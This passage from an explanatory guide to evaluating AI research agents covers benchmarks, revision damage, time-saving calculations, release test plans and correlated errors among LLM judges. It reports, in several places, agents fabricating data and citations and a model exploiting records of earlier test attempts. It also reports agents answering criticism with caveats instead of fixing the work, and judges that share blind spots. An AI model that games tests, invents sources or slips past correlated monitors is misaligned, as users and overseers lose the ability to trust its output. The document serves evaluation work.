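| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Each agent's damage averaged between 16% and 28% across the three kinds of request. Suppose the heat-pump report covers 16 criteria and an official asks the agent to add the cost of wiring. Damage from such requests averaged about 31%, so at that rate the agent would add the wiring but weaken or drop about five of the other points. In the experiment, coverage fell for four of the five agents after they added the missing point and stayed about the same for DR Tulu.

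Citations also got worse. When Perplexity's agent had to reflect and revise, 68% of its new reports contained no citations, and its citation faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points.

Two of the researchers checked 60 of the LLM judge's verdicts and agreed with about 96% of them, so grading errors probably explain little of the damage. Some of it may come from the variation that occurs whenever an agent writes a report again. But random variation would add about as much as it removed, and most of the reports got worse on average.

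Further rounds of feedback didn't solve the problem. After three rounds of requests for missing points, Perplexity's agent still fully covered only 66% of the points it had been asked to add. When one message listed several missing points, agents' coverage rose more and less of their existing content got worse. The housing office should therefore collect its corrections and send them together.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried two remedies on a smaller set of 75 questions. When OpenAI's agent had to add a missing point, turning the feedback into a detailed editing plan reduced the damage from 29.6% to 16.1%. Having a separate language model make the revision reduced it to 10.7%, but citation faithfulness fell by 30 points, compared with 22 points without either remedy.

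These were 2025 models, and newer ones may revise more carefully. The researchers also tried the stronger o3 version of OpenAI's agent on ten questions. When it added a missing point, it still damaged 19.1% of the criteria the report had already covered. An official can avoid the problem by asking only for the new passage and inserting it into the original report.

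## Is the work useful to the person who asked for it?

An agent's reports may all be accurate and still not help the people who asked for them. The housing office might already know everything in its heat-pump report, or spend longer checking the report than an official would have needed to write it. An official can also like a report and never use it, so satisfaction is not the same as usefulness.

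A developer can ask whether the person who requested the work would accept it, whether it saved time even after counting the time spent checking it, and whether it led to a better decision. Acceptance is the easiest to test because it requires only a finished piece of work and an expert to judge it.

### Comparing an agent's work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models' work with that of experienced professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and based each task on something they had produced at work. In one task, a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage. The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average.

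Another expert in the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabeled results, one of which is the professional's. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

In 2025, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. They particularly liked its layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as successes, but GDPval's public leaderboard also reports how often a model wins outright, according to Epoch AI. The results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September don't include GDPval.

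Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the 220 public tasks to compare newer models with one another. A panel judges the work rather than a single grader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. The ratings also don't show how the models compare with professionals.

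A model can score higher than its predecessor on one test of useful work and lower on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the GDPval tasks, but about 90 points higher on AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped working too early. On AA-Briefcase, its analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

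### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval's requests contain all the context a model needs, but real requests often don't. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing. The housing office's request is like these shorter ones because it doesn't mention wiring. GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software.

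The grading has limits too. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. They could sometimes guess which model had done the work, because responses from OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name. Appearance also matters. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and layout carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Clean PDFs are more useful, but a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that the facts are more accurate.

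A win rate also counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as the same loss. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, roughly 2% of all its work was catastrophic. If the housing office ordered 50 reports like these a year, it could expect about one to be catastrophic.

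### Would a consultant accept the report?

A report can be better than a professional's and still not be good enough to use. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) therefore sets a fixed standard for the kind of analysis management consultants produce. Experts wrote the requests, most of which contain traps for agents that rely on superficial patterns.

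Each report is put through about 15 factual checks. An expert also grades it from 0 to 3 on each of five qualities: data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, precision and format. The report is acceptable if it passes at least 80% of the checks and its average grade is at least 2.5. If grades are whole numbers, it can lose at most two of the 15 grading points.

The first version of the study had 42 requests. The researchers withdrew it to add more data, and the expanded version has 70:

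| Agent | Accepted (42 requests) | Accepted (70 requests) | Average score out of 100 (70 requests) | Reports with a zero for at least one quality (70 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 9.5% | 15.7% | 61.4 | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 21.4% | 12.9% | 52.6 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 9.5% | 12.9% | 38.5 | 41.4% |

Gemini led early, with nine accepted reports against four for each of the others, but its lead disappeared in the larger test. In that test, o3 had 11 accepted reports and the others had nine each, a difference small enough to be chance.

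The average scores differ much more because a report that scores zero on any one quality scores zero overall. The o3 agent rarely failed completely, but the number of acceptable reports it produced was barely higher than the others'. A client might therefore prefer it for a rough draft, but would have little reason to prefer any of the three for finished work.

For 45 of the 70 requests, none of the three agents produced an acceptable report. Even a client who ordered a report from all three and could recognize an acceptable one would have had one to use for only 25 requests, or 36%.

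The experts pointed to fabricated data in 48 of Claude's 70 reports, compared with 17 for o3 and 16 for Gemini, although a language model made these counts from their comments. In a report on delivery riders in India, Claude cited three real pages that aren't about deliveries: a data sheet for an electronic component and two questions from a programming forum.

A report that meets the standard may still have failed three of its 15 factual checks, while one that just misses it may need only an hour of corrections. One expert graded each report and a second reviewed the grades, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would independently agree. The agents tested are also older than the best ones now available.

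### Researchers who rejected an agent's answers to their own questions

The best judge of a report's usefulness may be someone who has already worked on the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data already given to a model that analyzes tables.

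Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus separate funds for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' judgment was the main problem. One tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data, found they didn't work and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both had more than half their model budget left.

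Parts of the work were still useful. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agent working on personas also found that training a model on only the style of harmful answers didn't make its behavior harmful more broadly, which interested the authors. A researcher might have gained more by asking for a literature review and a few quick experiments than by asking for a finished paper.

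The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail. The researchers acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and other records so others could check their interpretation.

They also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found more realistic data but again made no new contribution. Newer models may do better. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

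These results are consistent with the high GDPval scores because the tasks are so different. A GDPval request specifies what the professional needs, whereas the research agents had to decide which ideas were worth pursuing and when to give up on them. The heat-pump report falls in between because the office knows it wants a comparison, but the agent has to work out that wiring matters.

### A table that is 85% right

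In *The Deep Research problem*, published in February 2025, technology analyst Benedict Evans explained why a mostly accurate report may be of little use. He examined a table of smartphone use from OpenAI's advertisement for its research agent. The table listed 69% of smartphones in Japan as iPhones and 31% as Android, and cited two websites.

The first site measures web traffic rather than ownership, and it hadn't shown 69% for over a year. The second took its figures from a research firm that put Android at 63% and iPhones at 36%, almost the reverse. A Japanese regulator's survey found 53% for Android and 47% for iPhones.

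Evans argued that if 85% of a table is right and readers can't tell which part is wrong, they have to check every number, so they might as well do the work themselves. They would still have to check every number if a better model got 91% right.

The argument is strongest when checking a figure takes as long as finding it. Suppose a table has 20 figures, an official needs *f* minutes to find each one without the agent and *c* minutes to check it, and a share *e* of the figures is wrong. If the official checks every figure and finds the right value for each wrong one, the average time per figure is *c* + *ef*. The agent saves time only if

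*c* + *ef* < *f*, or *c* < (1 − *e*)*f*.

If finding a figure takes 12 minutes and 15% of the agent's figures are wrong, each check has to take less than 10.2 minutes for the agent to save time. With links that lead straight to the right passage, a check might take 4 minutes, and the whole table would take 116 minutes instead of 240. But if the official has to trace each figure through several websites, as Evans did, a check might take 12 minutes and the table 276, which is 36 minutes longer than without the agent.

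The formula also supports Evans's point about small improvements. If each check takes 4 minutes, raising accuracy from 85% to 91% cuts the time for the table only from 116 minutes to about 102. Better links that cut each check to 2 minutes would save 40 minutes, even with no gain in accuracy.

Evans also gives the main reply to his own argument, which is that errors in some work do little harm or are easy to see. If the housing office wants a list of 20 cities to call for advice, three bad entries waste only three short calls. Someone who knows a subject well can also spot many errors without looking anything up. Evans hasn't measured the time saved, but he estimates that an agent could cut the time he needs for a 20-page report in his own field from a couple of days to a couple of hours, including corrections.

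### What remains of the saving after checking?

Suppose an official would need four hours to compare the three subsidies alone. With an agent, the official spends half an hour writing the request and reading the report, and another hour and a half checking it. In 30% of cases the report is so poor that the official has to do the whole comparison again. The expected time is

0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 hours,

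so the agent saves 0.8 hours, or 20%. The saving depends heavily on the cost of checking and the chance of having to start again:

| Situation | Expected time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.2 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Checking takes 45 minutes | 2.45 hours | 1.55 hours |
| Only 10% of reports need a full redo | 2.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Half of the reports need a full redo | 4 hours | None |

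Errors that the official misses can use up the remaining saving of 0.8 hours per request. If 5% of the accepted reports contain an error that later takes 20 hours to fix, the fixes take an average of 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.7 hours per request, which would leave a saving of only six minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation from their GDPval data. Their professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 finished a task 90 times faster than a professional, but it won only 39% of its comparisons. The researchers assumed that the professional would redo the task whenever GPT-5 didn't win, which brought the average time to about 360 minutes and made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Using the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have taken longer than doing the work without it.

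Software recorded the review times used in this calculation, but the professionals reported the 404 minutes themselves, and other experts checked those reports for plausibility. If the professionals overstated their time by a quarter, the true figure would be 323 minutes, and the average saving would fall from about 44 minutes to 12.

The calculation makes the model look better than it is because it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also leaves out the review that a professional's work would often get too, which makes the model look worse by comparison.

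As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the total time. If a professional could use GPT-5.5's work whenever it won or tied, the average time would be about 109 + 0.151 × 404 = 170 minutes, 2.4 times as fast as working alone. If every review still took 109 minutes, even a perfect model would make the professional at most 404/109 = 3.7 times as fast. To save users more time, developers therefore have to make reports quicker to check as well as more accurate.

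A housing office can measure how much time the agent saves it by randomly assigning similar requests to officials with and without the agent. It should record the time until each report is ready to use, including time spent on instructions, checking and corrections. It should also ask the officials to estimate the time saved, but report those estimates separately, because people may remember how quickly the agent wrote the report and forget how long they spent correcting it.

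### Does the report lead to a better decision?

A report can pass review and save time without affecting what the office does. If the city was going to copy Northport's grant anyway, a good comparison may only confirm its choice. A report that takes longer to produce with an agent may still be worth the time if it leads to a better choice. Suppose the office would choose the best scheme 60% of the time without the agent and 70% with it, and a wrong choice costs €200,000. The agent's help is then worth 0.1 × €200,000 = €20,000 per decision on average, far more than an hour of an official's time costs.

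To measure usefulness, a developer could take past decisions with known results and give the agent only pages from before each decision. The developer would then randomly assign officials to receive either the agent's report or the usual material. But the developer would need about 350 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%. The model may also have learned the results of past decisions in training.

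As a simpler check, the housing official can write down which scheme they would choose and how sure they are before opening the report, then note afterward whether it changed their mind and which finding was responsible. This shows the official which claim to check first, though a change of mind doesn't prove that the new choice is better. If the official switched from Northport to Millbrook because of the wiring cost, that figure needs a careful check before the city acts on it.

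## How does a development team combine these checks?

Some checks take seconds, but others take days of an expert's time, so a team can't run every check on every version of an agent. Most teams start with a few tasks and automated graders, then bring in people where those graders prove unreliable. Anthropic's January 2026 guide describes this process from the first prototype to a live product.

### The first tasks

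Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A team can find these tasks in known bugs, users' complaints and the checks it already does by hand before each release. One task for the heat-pump agent might be based on its error in reporting Eastvale's old loan limit.

A small set of test tasks is enough at first because early changes have large effects. Anthropic started with about 20 queries that reflected real use when it built the research agent it described in June 2025. It says a small change to the instructions at this stage might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 tasks, that is a rise from 6 passes to 16, which is very unlikely to be luck. A rise from 80% to 85% is one extra pass and could easily be chance, so the set has to grow as the agent improves.

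The test set needs a reference solution for each task, wording that experts agree on, and a balanced mix of questions. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If every question had needed a search, a model that searched for everything would have looked perfect.

Every run should start from a clean state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records from earlier attempts.

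### One judge or several?

Anthropic advises teams to use code for checks that a fixed rule can decide, LLM judges for the rest, and people mainly to check the judges. A judge should be able to return "Unknown" when it lacks information, which makes it less likely to invent a reason for a verdict. Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each quality, such as coverage or sourcing.

Anthropic, by contrast, had tried several judges for its research agent and found that a single judge with a single set of instructions was the most consistent and agreed best with people. That judge scored factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool use.

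The criteria may matter more than the number of judges. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built and tested models for legal, tax and news research. The company compared several grading methods with the verdicts of four legal experts. A judge that gave one overall score had a correlation of 0.35 with the experts, and two methods that scored several general qualities reached 0.42 and 0.48. The company's method reached 0.78. It takes specific criteria from the correct answer to each question, then checks separately for unsupported claims and missing points. However, it needs an expert's answer to every question, and the company was testing its own method.

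When the criteria are clear, a good LLM judge can be about as accurate as a person. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria for research reports, after removing criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The best judge scored 94.7% and people averaged 94.5%, while guessing would score 50%.

A team still has to compare its judges with people regularly, and people also notice problems that the judge's instructions don't cover. Anthropic's testers saw that early versions of its research agent tended to choose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank highly in search engines) over academic papers and personal blogs with better information. The judge's rubric covered source quality, but Anthropic credits the human testers with finding this bias. Adding advice on choosing sources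 to the agent's instructions helped correct it.

### How Thomson Reuters built its tests

Thomson Reuters follows six steps to build a test. It looks for skills that public benchmarks don't cover, and has specialists write questions, answers and rubrics. A language model screens these for obvious mistakes before a senior reviewer checks them. The team then chooses a scoring method, freezes the finished version so that the test is the same for every model, and regularly replaces questions that have become too easy.

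Its test of long research reports has 53 legal, 48 tax and 100 journalism questions. The rubrics separate required points from helpful ones, and a helpful point enters the calculation only if the report earns it. Suppose a heat-pump report fully covers six of eight required points, partly covers one, and also covers two of three helpful points. Its completeness is

(6 + 0.5 + 2) / (8 + 2) = 85%.

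Leaving out the third helpful point does not lower the score. A report that contradicts a required point gets zero for that point, the same as a report that omits it, although the contradiction could do more harm.

To set the weights, the researchers asked experts which quality had mattered most to their impression of 72 reports. Completeness counts for about 40% of the overall score, factuality for 35%, relevance for 20% and coherence for 5%. Nearly all the large models had almost perfect scores for relevance and coherence, so those qualities gave each of them about 25 points. A team that looked only at the overall score would underestimate how much the models differed in completeness and factuality.

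The company also had 35 legal editors write 3,035 tasks and compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the automatic legal research test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8 and the larger Thomson model scored 88.9. But the editors preferred Thomson's answers to legal questions in almost two thirds of comparisons with Opus 4.8.

These results are compatible because the automatic test gave both models the same tools, while in the blind study Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Opus searched the web. The automatic test is therefore better for choosing a model, and the blind study is closer to what a customer would experience.

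### A week lost to a bad rubric

*How Similarweb Evaluates Long-Form Agent Research Reports with LangSmith* (Korni, 2026) describes the risk of trusting an overall score too much. Similarweb estimates how many people visit websites, and its agent writes reports from these estimates. Software checks which tools the agent used, and a judge scores each quality of the new report and compares it with a report from an earlier, accepted version.

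The overall score fell after the team made a small change to the agent's instructions. The reports looked good, but the team trusted the score and spent most of a week undoing the change, adjusting it and testing again. Then somebody read the judge's comments on each criterion and found that the new reports cited more sources, which raised one score, but many of those sources were vague, which lowered another.

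The team rewrote the rubric to reward named sources for specific claims rather than simply more sources. Under the revised criterion, the score for a report with nine references, most of them unnamed, fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

Korni concludes that the change had been good. The account doesn't fully support this, because the change had introduced vague sources, which the revised rubric penalizes more heavily, and Korni doesn't report the new version's overall score under that rubric. The case is better evidence that an average can hide a conflict between criteria. The company behind LangSmith, the testing software that Similarweb used, published the account on its blog.

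### Before and after a release

Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests contain tasks the agent often fails, so they show whether it is improving. Regression tests contain tasks it should nearly always pass. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression set.

A judge's accuracy can differ between versions of an agent, as it can between agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Li had three judges compare 20 pairs of programming-agent versions, then checked the results by running the code. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. Correcting the verdicts with error rates measured on the old version increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. People should therefore grade new work from both versions before a release.

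The results also have to affect the release decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic release check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but its rubric had no category for mistakes in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so it recorded nearly all of these as problems with "brand voice". The release check didn't use the judge's scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

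After release, the team can monitor errors, costs and the time each task takes. Monitoring covers requests that nobody thought to test, but the team finds the problems only after they have reached users. Anthropic's users complained that its research agent was "not finding obvious information", and the company couldn't tell why until it began recording the agent's steps.

In an A/B test, the team randomly gives users either the old or the new version and compares the results. This works best for a product with many users. Suppose a housing service produces 50 reports a month and wants to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share that officials accept. It would need about 350 reports per version, which would take 14 months to collect.

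Anthropic therefore also recommends reviewing complaints continually and reading a sample of transcripts every week. It reserves large human studies for checking LLM judges and for questions that only people's opinions can settle.

### A test plan for the heat-pump agent

A team preparing the heat-pump agent for release might begin with 40 tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
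| Known answer | 12 | How much does Northport pay per household? |
| Full report | 16 | Compare three subsidies and recommend one |
| Old or conflicting pages | 6 | What is Eastvale's current loan limit? |
| No findable answer | 6 | How many loans went unpaid, if the city has never published a figure? |

The agent does each task five times using saved web pages, for a total of 200 runs. At one to three dollars per run, this costs $200 to $600. The team varies the wording of the requests and applies these checks:

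| Question | Automatic check | Human review | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Code compares short answers with the key | An energy specialist researches 60 random claims, two from each of 30 reports | More than three wrong claims, or any error that would change a recommendation |
| Sourcing | Code tests the links, and a judge compares claims with the saved pages | A researcher reviews 50 of the judge's verdicts and all its "Unknown" answers | An invented link, or support for fewer than 90% of cited claims |
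| Usefulness | A judge applies a rubric that includes the cost of wiring | Two housing officials read ten reports and decide whether they would use them | Either official rejects more than two reports |
| Reliability | Software counts successes over five runs | An engineer reads the transcript of every failed regression test | The same regression task fails at least twice in five runs |

The human reviews take about three working days if a claim takes 10 minutes to research, a report 30 minutes to read and a verdict 5 minutes to review. The team can run the automatic checks after every change and save the reviews for releases.

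The team uses judgment to set the limits, but it can calculate how likely an agent is to meet them. If 2% of the agent's claims are wrong, there is a 97% chance of no more than three errors among the 60 claims. If 10% are wrong, the chance is about 14%.

Blocking a release after a single regression failure would be too strict. Suppose there are 20 regression tasks and the agent passes each run 99% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is

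1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Requiring two failures on the same task lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 2%. If a change cuts the success rate on one task to 50%, this rule still has an 81% chance of detecting it.

The team shouldn't block a release just because the average score fell slightly, since with 40 tasks and an average success rate of 80%, the standard error can be as high as 6 points. The 50 verdicts for human review should come equally from the old and new versions, although 25 from each are only enough to detect a large change in the judge's accuracy.

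After the release, an engineer reads ten transcripts a week, and the specialist researches 30 random claims a month. Every confirmed complaint becomes a new task.

### Why several checks may miss the same error

Anthropic compares a set of checks to slices of Swiss cheese, because one check can catch errors that another misses. This works only if the checks don't all miss the same errors.

Suppose three checks miss 30%, 40% and 50% of the errors in a report. If their misses are independent, all three miss

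0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%.

Now suppose that none of the three can detect 20% of the errors, perhaps because the agent accurately cites outdated pages and every check relies on those pages. The checks still miss 30%, 40% and 50% overall, so they miss 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% of the remaining errors. If those misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.375 ≈ 21%.

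The team would miss more than three times as many errors as it expected. In the worst case, the other two checks catch none of the errors that the best one misses, and 30% of the errors go undetected.

An agent and a judge built on the same model may make the same mistakes, such as misreading a table or accepting a false statement. In Thomson Reuters' safety tests, the model GLM-5.2 wrote most of the basic test questions, graded the answers and was one of the five models tested. Chen, Parker and colleagues warn readers about this overlap.

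Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If the models' errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

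*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If a team uses better models as judges, each may therefore miss fewer errors, but the judges may be more likely to miss the same ones.

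Asking the same judge again may not help either. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge examined each transcript three times, and the majority verdict was used. This method missed 42 unsupported claims. The judge had missed 32 of them all three times and flagged the other ten only once.

### Measuring the overlap

A team can measure the overlap by planting known errors in reports and running every check on all of them. Suppose that, out of 100 planted errors, the citation judge misses 30 and the rubric judge misses 40. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 12. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses:

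share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If both judges miss the same 22 errors, the correlation between their misses is about 0.45. The rubric judge catches 60% of all the errors, but only 8 of the 30 (27%) that the citation judge misses. The 27% measures how much the rubric judge adds to the citation judge.

Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so the team should also record which checks failed to catch each confirmed error. This record will still omit errors that nobody has found.

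Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Two judges each assess two opposite claims, one at a time, such as "Northport's scheme has cost more than Eastvale's" and "Northport's scheme has not cost more than Eastvale's". Exactly one is true, so if both judges accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The test gives only the minimum number of shared mistakes, because it can't detect cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

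When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Such a change may do little because, according to the formula, the overlap also depends on how often each check is wrong. A more accurate second check may therefore help more than one that merely comes from a different company.

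Checks that work in different ways may make fewer of the same errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that verifies reasoning step by step with two judges that assess a solution as a whole. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two of them.

When checking a research agent, a judge can also look for evidence the agent ignored. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyze 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the agent's error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A judge that reads only the heat-pump report and Eastvale's old loan page will probably accept the old limit. If it also reads the other pages the agent opened, it may find the notice of the new limit. If the agent never opened that notice, the judge needs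 to run its own search.
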